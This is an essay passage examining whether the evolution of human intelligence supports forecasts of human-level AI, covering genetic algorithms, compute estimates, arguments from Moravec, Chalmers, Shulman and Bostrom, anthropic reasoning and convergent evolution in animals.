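# Do comparisons with evolution support forecasts of when AI reaches human-level intelligence?

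## Natural selection, designed search and what a forecast needs

The evolutionary argument holds that engineers should be able to produce human-level artificial intelligence (AI) before long, because natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer or a plan, and engineers can plan. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) defines human-level AI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition does not require an exact match, because software already outdoes people in many fields. Versions of the argument go back to the 1970s, and a prominent 2020 forecast includes an estimate of how much computation took place in evolving brains.

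Blind natural selection took something like a billion years to get from the first nerve cells to people. Nobody can convert that time directly into years of engineering, but the amount of searching that went on in it might be evidence about when engineers will build AI with human-level intelligence.

### Natural selection as a search

A search here is any process that tries candidate designs and keeps the better ones, whether or not anyone guides it. Natural selection is a search because offspring differ from their parents and from one another (variation), they resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (selection). Where all three conditions hold, useful traits accumulate.

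In natural selection, "better" means only "leaves more descendants". Intelligence is a side effect, as Legg (2008) points out in *Machine Super Intelligence*, and it is more useful in some ecological niches than in others. It also has drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom mention that a larger brain uses more energy and slows growth to maturity, and that in a deadly enough environment an animal dies before it can benefit from what it learns.

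A genetic algorithm is a computer search by variation and selection. Suppose six stones weigh 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 11 kilograms, and the task is to divide them between the pans of a scale so that it balances. A string of six digits can describe any division. Each digit stands for one stone, in order of weight, and is 1 if the stone goes in the left pan and 0 if it goes in the right. The program starts with four random strings and scores each by the difference in weight between the pans.

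| String | Left pan (kg) | Right pan (kg) | Difference (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101000 | 7 | 29 | 22 |
| 011110 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| 100101 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 000011 | 19 | 17 | 2 |

It discards the top two rows and breeds from the bottom two, cutting each string in the middle and joining the front half of each to the back half of the other. One child is 100011, with 21 kilograms against 15, which is worse than either parent. The other is 000101, which balances the scale with 18 kilograms on each side.

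That was lucky, and the problem is tiny, with only 64 possible strings, four of which balance. With sixty stones there would be about 10^18 strings. The example also shows why these programs normally flip a few digits at random as well (mutation). Both surviving parents had the 3 and 5 kilogram stones on the right and the 11 kilogram stone on the left, so without mutation all their descendants would have had those three stones in the same places. Legg treats this loss of variety as one of the main problems of large-scale artificial evolution. If selection is too harsh, the whole population ends up as close relatives of one early success.

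The fitness function is the test that scores the candidates. In the example, it is the difference in weight between the pans, and a programmer can write it without knowing which division balances. According to Shulman and Bostrom, running the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of the search. Subtracting two weights takes very little, but to score candidate minds, the program would plausibly have to simulate each one's development, learning and behaviour.

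In genetic programming, the candidates are programs. Breeding swaps a piece of one program for a piece of another, and the fitness function runs the resulting program and scores its output.

### Where a designer's knowledge can enter

Below, "foresight" means a designer's use of knowledge about the goal to improve a search. A designer can apply it to three parts of the search: the tests, the variations and the starting point.

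If the program had scored the stones only as "balanced" or "not balanced", all four starting strings would have failed equally, and selection could not have favoured any of them. Scoring by the difference in kilograms gives partial credit to strings that come closer to balance. Legg stresses that a smooth and reliable fitness function can make even a search over very many variables fairly easy, while a misleading one can make a simple problem practically unsolvable. For evolving minds, he suggests starting with trivial pattern-recognition tasks and adding harder ones as the candidates improve, always checking that they can still do the easy ones.

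A designer can also choose what counts as a small change. When the pans are nearly level, swapping two stones of similar weight is more promising than flipping a random digit. The corresponding choice in a search for minds is what to build the candidates from, such as networks of artificial neurons or code in some programming language. Each option makes some designs easy to reach and others hard. Legg thought in 2008 that nobody knew which was best.

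An old rule of thumb gives a starting point for problems like the one with the stones: go from heaviest to lightest and always add to the lighter pan. For these six stones, it gives 18 against 18 without any search. For AI, Legg similarly suggests starting from a model of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in language, planning and reasoning, and letting artificial evolution tune it. An engineer can also skip the roughly three billion years that life took to get from simple cells to multicellular bodies.

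So foresight can improve search efficiency, meaning how few trials a search needs to reach a given result, by any factor from one upwards. This doesn't establish how large the factor is for intelligence, and the rule for the stones works only because people understand addition very well. In his lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution and comparatively easy for a modern civilisation. He attributes this to theory, planning and foresight, and notes that people have less time and fewer resources than evolution had.

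Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, sees a smaller difference between evolution and human design. He argues that both run essentially the same process of trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes, but that human designers speed it up because they can predict how simple situations will turn out. He also explains how either process can succeed even though the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. Thirty parts with two options each give about a billion designs, but if the parts form six sub-assemblies of five, and each sub-assembly can be tested by itself, there are only 6 × 32 = 192 things to try. Evolution built in stages like this, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs. The saving depends on being able to test each stage separately, and a partly built mind may be hard to test.

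### Running a mind and finding its design

Estimates of computation use two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and is used to measure the *amount* of computing. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, which is the *rate* of computing. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^17 is two orders of magnitude more than 10^15.

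Legg estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 operations per second, by multiplying about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by about 100 signals per second. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain uses about 10^24 FLOP in the roughly one billion seconds, or 32 years, a person takes to reach peak productivity. But an infant begins with a brain whose layout and learning abilities evolution has already supplied, so this total excludes the computation needed to find that design. Cotra puts the whole evolutionary search at about 10^41 FLOP for all the animal brains in evolutionary history, seventeen orders of magnitude more than one upbringing.

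A forecast can be badly wrong if it confuses the computing power needed to run a human-level AI with the computation needed to find its design. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the fastest supercomputer of their day ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, which is Legg's estimate for a brain, but nobody had human-level AI. The estimate may have been too low, as Legg reports molecular neuroscientists tended to think, or researchers may have lacked the design.

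Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looks back on thirty years of his own estimates of the computing power needed to run human-level intelligence, which rose from 10^12 operations per second to 10^13 and then 10^14. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, also compares capacity, finding that computers' capacity had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did in human evolution. Dividing a billion years by ten million gives a century, but this calculation accounts only for the growth in machine capacity, not for how fast people learn what to run on the machines.

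### Four conclusions that are easy to run together

People who argue from evolution may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that human-level AI is *possible*. One physical mechanism with a human-level mind is enough to show this, and the brain is one. The argument would be just as good if brains had come about in some way other than evolution. Legg accepts this claim but warns that building such a machine could still be beyond human abilities.

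Human-level AI is *feasible* if engineers could build it with the time, talent and equipment they can expect to have. Evolution provides some evidence for this, since a problem that a blind process solved may not be extremely hard. But the inference holds only if evolution succeeded without extraordinary luck and engineers are at least roughly as good as natural selection at whatever the job requires. Luck is hard to rule out because observers can only find themselves on a planet where observers evolved, however rare such planets are (an observation selection effect).

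Someone may also conclude that the computation needed has an *upper bound*, an amount that would be enough. In slides, Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. To put a number on it, one needs to estimate evolution's computation and decide whether to count only brains or also bodies and surroundings. One also has to assume again that a rerun of evolution would usually succeed. Even a sound upper bound doesn't establish how much computation is actually needed, because if 10^41 FLOP would be enough, 10^30 might be too.

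The final claim is that human-level AI will arrive *by a given date*, but nothing discussed so far includes a date. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, concludes from evolution that AI will come "before long", and suggests reading that as "within centuries". Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, starts from the same fact about evolution and thinks human equivalence is possible by perhaps the next decade. Since they share that fact, something else must account for the difference between decades and centuries.

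### What a date needs

Forecasting a date depends on three quantities. The first is the computation required at a given level of knowledge. Better methods lower this requirement, so a forecaster has to specify which methods are assumed, and Cotra uses those of 2020. The second is the growth of available computation, through cheaper chips and bigger budgets. The third is the growth of knowledge, which yields algorithms that do the same job with fewer operations. Multiplying the available computation by the gain from better algorithms gives *effective compute*, and the forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.

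If R is the requirement, C the computation available in the base year, g the yearly growth factor of computation and a that of algorithms, then

years to wait = log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(g × a).

Suppose that R is twelve orders of magnitude above C. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives two yearly growth factors for effective compute: 3.6, which Cotra's forecast assumed, and 10.7, a later estimate based largely on data from 2020 to 2025. The wait is about 22 years at the lower rate and about 12 at the higher. An error of a factor of a million in R moves the date by about eleven years at the lower rate and six at the higher.

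Evolutionary history bears only on R. It provides no evidence about the growth of chip budgets or the pace of new ideas, which are facts about an industry.

The formula also assumes that knowledge grows smoothly, which people have disputed from the start. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. In an exchange with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that if a field is short of knowledge, there is no particular reason for its progress to track computing power. Chalmers, too, considers software a bigger bottleneck than hardware. If human-level AI requires a new idea, a growth rate fitted to past improvements may be a poor guide to when somebody will have it.

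### Who has argued from evolution

Moravec, then at Stanford, made the case in 1976 by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. In the 1978 version of his companion essay, he stated the principle that if something evolved, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task".

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, discussed artificial evolution as one route to machine intelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis. He thought it would take much less work than repeating natural evolution, but feared that computers would still be too slow. Two years later the philosopher David Chalmers condensed the argument into two premises. Shulman and Bostrom analysed it in 2012, separating a general claim about how hard the problem is from a specific claim about running genetic algorithms, and focused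 the discussion on the observation selection effect. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the analysis to a much wider readership in 2014.

In 2020, Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used evolution as an input to a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Her evolution anchor, the 10^41 FLOP, is one of several biologically based estimates of the computation needed to train such a system, and she doubts that it is the best of them.

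## The philosophical argument from evolution to machine intelligence

### The argument from Turing to Bostrom

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter could not expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt, and would have to build one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened this process to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help.

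In 1976, Moravec turned the comparison into an argument about timing. In a section headed "Harangue", after describing intelligent octopuses, crows, dolphins and elephants, he wrote that such examples should give "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He made a milder claim in the 1978 version, where he expected success to take about as long as other technological accomplishments have taken. That version's principle that evolved things can't be impossibly difficult to design also implies that we shouldn't expect to find anything in nature that is too difficult for our technology to build.

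Moravec's comparison with flight is mostly about power. He points out that flying is very difficult with an engine too weak for its weight, such as the steam engines in Samuel Langley's aircraft, while with enough power even a shingle will fly. Builders can refine the aerodynamics after they have flown some bad aeroplanes. He compares the engine to computing power in AI. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations per second to images of a million points. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, took about 160 seconds to perform one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He thought electronics could close a gap of roughly that size in a decade. His claim of "short order" therefore rests on a forecast about electronics, not on the octopus example.

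More computing power helps only if there are programs to run on it. Moravec believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, which shares his general optimism, calls this belief "simply false".

Chalmers needed the argument as one step in a longer one. His 2010 paper argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, that people or machines will soon extend it beyond the most intelligent person, and that superintelligence will follow. Evolution comes in only as support for the claim that human-level AI will exist:

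1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If it did, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument for the second premise is that people have intelligence and forethought, which in principle should make them much faster than evolution.

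Chalmers says one could resist the argument by holding that evolution had superintelligent help, needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To clarify the argument, he inserts the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, and he counts extraordinary luck as a miracle. This makes the second premise more plausible but the first less certain. It is settled biology that evolution produced human intelligence, but much less settled that it did so without extraordinary luck. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, and he cautions that the pioneers of one AI method after another, including artificial evolution, made optimistic predictions that failed, even though many had not been obviously unreasonable.

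In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explicitly includes foresight in the argument. He argues that because blind evolution has produced human-level general intelligence at least once, genetic programs designed and guided by an intelligent programmer should be able to do so far more efficiently. This claim is about efficiency relative to evolution, so a method could use a billionth of the computation evolution used and still need far more than anyone could obtain.

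Bostrom doesn't share Moravec's confidence. He agrees that engineers have achieved flight, sonar, magnetic navigation, chemical weapons and light detection, all of which evolution produced earlier. But he says they still lag far behind evolution in self-repair, immune defence and morphogenesis, the process by which a body grows into its shape. He concludes that evolutionary arguments, without further elaboration, can't meaningfully constrain expectations about how hard human-level AI is to build or when it will arrive.

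The areas where engineers lag behind evolution are a problem for Moravec's 1978 principle. In 2014 nobody could build anything like an immune system, which every mammal has. Moravec could answer that technology will get there eventually, and that may well be right, but then the principle doesn't help forecast when.

### Shulman and Bostrom's two reconstructions

Shulman and Bostrom give two versions of the argument because evolution's success doesn't show which method engineers would use. The table paraphrases both.

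| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Fact (shared) | Evolution produced human intelligence. | Evolution produced human intelligence. |
| Luck (shared) | If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce. | If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce. |
| Link to engineering | If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our past. |
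| Timing | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long. | None needed, since the premise about computers already includes "before long". |
| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level AI before long. | Genetic algorithms will produce human-level AI before long. |

"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with a scenario in which it develops on only one in 10^1000 such planets. Because of the observation selection effect, we would find that intelligence had evolved on our own planet in either case, so the luck premise, without which both arguments fail, needs other evidence.

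The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the advantage of specifying a method, though not necessarily the best or easiest one. It depends on enough computing power and a competent version of the search, not on a general faith in engineers' ingenuity. But Shulman and Bostrom find that the computing power needed for a straightforward rerun of evolution is far out of reach, and that a clever search might have to reduce it by as many as thirty orders of magnitude. They have no estimate of how large the reduction would be. Without one, they say, a proponent has to rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty, whose premises may be easier to support on intuitive grounds.

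They are willing to grant that argument's timing premise, but it seems questionable because "not extremely difficult" doesn't specify a length of time. Many problems that nobody would call extremely difficult for a civilisation might still take it two hundred years to solve. A proponent could define any problem that takes that long as extremely difficult, which would make the timing premise true by definition. The whole prediction would then depend on the link to engineering, which would amount to the claim that engineers can soon do whatever evolution can do reliably.

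### From evolution's success to an engineer's

Calling human intelligence "non-hard" for evolution means that evolution usually produces it when given a whole planet of animals and hundreds of millions of years. This does not imply that engineers could produce it soon, because they have much less time and far fewer trials. They would need some other advantage to compensate.

Human ingenuity is the obvious candidate, but Shulman and Bostrom give two warnings about relying on it. First, optimism about human problem-solving, or about AI researchers in particular, needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Natural selection produced brains without any engineers, so its success can't show how good engineers are, and someone who takes their ability for granted comes close to assuming the conclusion. Second, too much optimism makes the argument irrelevant. If AI researchers are clever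 enough to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, they will probably build human-level AI whether or not intelligence was hard to evolve, so evolution's success adds no support.

A toy calculation shows where the argument makes a difference. Suppose the difficulty of producing human-level intelligence is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and that evolution's success, if it wasn't due to luck, shows that the difficulty is at most 6.

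| Hardest problem engineers can solve | Chance of success, ignoring evolution | Chance of success, given that evolution succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Evolution's success in producing intelligence matters most if engineers are about as capable as evolution, in which case it raises the chance of human-level AI by forty percentage points. It matters little if engineers are much less capable, and not at all if they can solve every problem. A proponent therefore has to know roughly how capable engineers are compared with evolution, and the history of life can't settle that.

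The calculation also makes the generous assumption that difficulty for evolution and difficulty for engineers can be measured on a single scale. The 1976 *Comments* object that some designs are open to a designer but not to evolution. Bostrom's examples show that evolution also routinely does things that engineers so far can't. If different things are hard for evolution and for engineers, a difficulty of "at most 6" for evolution might be an 8 for engineers, or a 2.

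### Birds and the first aeroplane

Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not when people would achieve it. A Roman who cited them to predict human flight within three centuries would have been wrong, as would anyone who made the same prediction before 1603, three hundred years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. These animals provided the same evidence nearly two thousand years before that flight as they did one year before it, so the evidence couldn't show how much of the wait was left.

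Birds weren't a very good guide to the design of flying machines. Early inventors who watched them first thought of flapping wings powered by their own muscles, and nobody proposed using engines until the age of steam. Bostrom notes that the first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings. He leaves open whether machine intelligence will resemble flight or combustion, which people first mastered by copying natural fires. If engineers copy the brain, when they succeed will depend on how fast brain science advances, which he considers hard to predict.

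Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes a character called Shorty, who forecasts when people will achieve flight from the date when engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. An objector replies that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. People might likewise have to adjust their blueprints after each generation of crashed machines, in which case the date when engines became powerful enough would hardly matter. According to the essay's data, Shorty was entirely correct about flight.

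This argument improves on simply pointing out that birds exist, because it includes something that changes over time. Birds give a threshold for the power needed to fly, and the history of engines gives the date when engines reached it. Moravec's argument has the same form, with computing power in place of engine power, so his emphasis on power looks sensible.

Flight is only one case, though, and everyone who now studies it knows how it turned out. Matching a bird's muscle shows only that a flying machine could run. People still had to find a design that worked, and for flight that search was short. For intelligence, the corresponding threshold is the computing rate of a brain. By Legg's estimate, the fastest supercomputer had reached it by 2012, when nobody had human-level AI. Shorty could reasonably allow some years for experiments, especially while such machines are rare and expensive,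 but the length of that delay depends on how quickly people can find the design, which is the point in dispute.

### When engineers overtake evolution

The best reply to the objection about birds is that the argument rests on a trend. Shulman and Bostrom describe proponents as reasoning that engineers have already far outdone evolution in some areas and will probably overtake it in the rest fairly soon. The Roman could cite few such cases, but someone writing in 1976 could cite many more, and each new one is some reason to expect the next. The trend is also the right kind of evidence for the link to engineering, because it comes from what engineers have done.

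Moravec offers only one case, and Bostrom's examples show how easily the choice of cases can produce either answer. A fair test would start with a list of things evolution can do, drawn up without considering how well engineers have done at them. The list would have to include immune defence as well as flight.

Each item would then need a measure. AI Impacts (2020) has worked out measures for flight, one of which multiplies mass by distance travelled and divides by the energy used. Someone still has to decide what is allowed. AI Impacts allows flyers that spend some of their time gliding, and notes that albatrosses and butterflies use air currents and that the Airbus Zephyr S uses solar power as it flies. It also mentions that one could measure turning, hovering or landing instead, and a machine that beats every bird at moving mass over a distance might be worse than a hummingbird at hovering.

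The next step would be to date when engineers surpassed evolution at each capability, and to compare that order with some measure of how hard each capability was to evolve, such as how long it took or how many lineages evolved it independently. If engineers had generally been quicker to surpass evolution at capabilities that were easier to evolve, the link to engineering would have real support, and one could roughly guess where intelligence belongs in the order. If there were no such pattern, the evolution of intelligence would be poor evidence about engineers' prospects of building it.

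Some cases of engineers matching or surpassing evolution are stronger evidence about machine intelligence than others. Aeroplanes that outperform birds are weak evidence about reasoning, and even success at a mental task may not generalise. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which outperform people but use algorithms that are hard to adapt to other cognitive tasks. Better evidence would be a series of cases in which engineers matched animals at learning, perception and planning with methods that also worked on other tasks.

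A long and reliable record of this kind would again make the comparison with evolution largely redundant. A forecaster who had it could extrapolate directly from the engineering record and would need evolution only as a benchmark, much as Shorty needs the bird only for a number.

### Replies to Chalmers

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues to Chalmers's paper in 2012. Chalmers counts 26 contributions, about seven of them wholeheartedly sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but few dealt with the evolutionary argument. Awret (2012), summarising the replies in *Introduction*, connects that argument with the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky and with Shulman and Bostrom. He also mentions the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who argues that artificial evolution isn't extendible. That objection is about whether people could improve the method enough to go beyond human level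 after reaching it, so it doesn't challenge the evolutionary premise.

Plotnitsky objects that if the evolution of intelligence depended on a sufficiently complex process, nobody may be able to reproduce it artificially in the relevant time. Chalmers concedes that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve much more complexity than the brain they produced. But he says the argument requires only a process that is similar in the relevant ways and produces an intelligent system, perhaps by quite a different route. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against the possibility that the necessary complexity is out of reach for centuries. He would be surprised if it were, and he points to some strong accomplishments of artificial evolution in its first few decades.

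This reply is effective against the objection that evolution would have to be rerun exactly. It is weaker against the objection that nobody knows which parts of evolutionary history were essential, because researchers can't deliberately design a process that resembles evolution in the relevant ways until they know which ways are relevant. Early successes on much smaller problems don't settle which parts were essential.

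The argument is stronger against the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who holds that designing a greater-than-human intelligence would require complete knowledge of ourselves and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answers that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence without such self-knowledge, by a route quite different from the human one. Natural selection produced brains without any theoretical understanding, so such understanding isn't strictly necessary. This holds even if evolution was very lucky, although luck would matter a great deal to anyone trying to repeat the result.

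Chalmers says less about the observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom raise. He is fairly sympathetic to one of the principles of reasoning they discuss, which favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, and he agrees that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is evidence for that view. But the worries about complexity and luck lead him to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and the primary role to brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes on a machine.

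Chalmers's timescale has little to do with evolution either. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He said he was cautious because the right algorithms are hard to find and because his impression was that most neuroscientists thought forecasts of early brain emulation were overoptimistic. Two years later he defended "within centuries" with what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another century for whatever important structure remained, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

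## What life on Earth shows about how hard intelligence is to evolve

Both versions of the evolutionary argument need the premise that evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar to explain why the evolution of intelligence on Earth isn't enough to support this premise. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it isn't that hard. But observers can only evolve on a planet where intelligence does, so they would find that it evolved on theirs even if it arose on only one planet in 10^1000.

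### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Whether our existence is evidence about how easily intelligence evolves depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows the set-up. You are one of them and learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

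Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as a random draw from a reference class, a set of observers such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone is in your position either way. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. The probability of heads is then 100/101.

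Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you know your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that your room number is low exactly cancels this, since ten people have low room numbers in either case.

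| | Probability of heads before learning the room number | Probability of heads after learning it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

An analogy in Shulman's slides makes SIA attractive. A radio show tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory after heads, or a hundred after tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. SIA treats existing like getting the call. One can object that the directory lists real people who weren't called, whereas God had no existing group of uncreated people to choose from.

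Now suppose the rooms are planets, and you initially think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved doesn't change those odds, because every member of the class would observe the same thing on either hypothesis. Traits that our ancestors could have done without can change the odds. If echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, finding it here favors 100% over 1% by a factor of a hundred.

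Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as hard evolution would, so SIA favours it by 10^1000 to one. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that all the other evidence favours hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. The odds would still be 10^976 to one in favour of easy evolution, so a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent on it.

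SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. We appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and if intelligence usually arose much sooner, fewer observers would be on planets where it arose so late. We also see no aliens, who might have settled here before us if they were common. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore still think that intelligence is some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

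Some people reject SIA because it gives such confident answers to other questions too. Under SIA, anyone who assigns any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it, without any astronomical evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory on which each planet has 10^10^100 copies of itself on "other planes". They set SIA aside but acknowledge that it would reverse their conclusion.

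Defenders of SIA can accept these consequences, and for them the luck premise is nearly settled. But without a strong independent case for SIA, it seems unwise to base a forecast on it, because it would give the same answer almost regardless of what biologists found. Forecasters who don't assume SIA need to look at what else evolved, and when.

### Clever animals outside the human line

Observers will always find that their own lineage reached human-level intelligence, which is an observation selection effect. This effect doesn't guarantee that other species on their planet will be intelligent, so convergent evolution, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, can provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve without the same bias.

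Shulman and Bostrom discuss octopuses, crows and elephants. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without prior training and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and can pass the mirror test for self-recognition.

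These animals are strong evidence that evolving from a worm's nervous system to a brain like a crow's doesn't take extraordinary luck. If each such transition had only a one in a million chance of happening on a planet like ours, we would expect to find only the one that led to us.

But all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins, the opsins, and some regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had. The worm from which these animals descend might similarly have had some obscure feature that hardly ever evolves and that made big brains possible later. This would matter to AI developers only if their own building blocks lacked the feature. Shulman and Bostrom take this possibility a little more seriously for early neurons than for things like Earth's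 geology, though they note that computer models of single neurons have predicted the behavior of real ones impressively well.

Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. If an octopus thinks by methods that can't be extended to human-level reasoning, we can learn little about AI from how easily its brain evolved.

Research on birds bears on both doubts. According to the 2025 review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, corvids and parrots with brains of 1 to 25 grams have cognitive abilities on a par with those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh around 400 grams. Birds and mammals separated about 324 million years ago and then developed completely different forebrains. Yet the review lists four features that evolved convergently and may be necessary for complex cognition in birds: large numbers of neurons in association areas, a region analogous to the mammalian prefrontal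 cortex, a dense supply of dopamine, and a neural basis for working memory.

It is harder to tell whether the circuits themselves arose independently, and recent comparisons of genes and development give mixed evidence. According to the summary in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (2026), mammals, birds and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp the activity of other neurons, but the excitatory neurons of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, have diverged. *Adult Striatal Neurogenesis* (2025) reports that the region below the pallium develops in very similar ways in birds and mammals. Anatomists still disagree about which divisions of the pallium correspond across vertebrates, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026).

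Birds and mammals most likely inherited many of the same brain components from a common ancestor but evolved much of their higher circuitry separately. If so, crows are good evidence that an early vertebrate brain can be extended in more than one way to something like a chimpanzee's abilities, but poor evidence that the components themselves were easy to evolve.

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but this may not mean that the last stretch of its evolution is hard. The first species to get there may prevent others from following, as people have driven many species extinct and occupy the niche of dominant tool user. Most civilisations would then be the only one on their planet even if the last stretch were easy. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, also question how special people are.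 They cite a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in people that lacks precursors in other animals. They also suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, though even a clear case would involve species that already had most of our brain.

Shulman concludes that convergent evolution leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm's nervous system, there may be a hard step between the cleverest other animals and humans, or the worm's nervous system may have been an extremely lucky design.

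Another worry is that the clever land animals may all depend on a single accident. In older estimates, the brains of land vertebrates grew little relative to their bodies during the Mesozoic Era, the age of the dinosaurs, and then grew more after the mass extinction that ended it 66 million years ago. If dinosaurs were keeping clever animals from evolving, crows, elephants and people all needed a disaster big enough to remove the dinosaurs but small enough to spare birds and mammals. Body size alone doesn't explain the delay. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) points out that animals had bodies large enough for a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years. Octopuses might not have needed the same accident, but their soft bodies rarely fossilise, so it is hard to tell when their brains grew.

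The objection is reasonable as a claim about how often intelligence evolves, but it matters less for engineering, because a programmer whose simulated population has stopped improving can delete the dominant type and continue the simulation. Intelligence could be rare in the universe because the right disasters are rare, and still not be hard to design.

### What the timing of evolution shows

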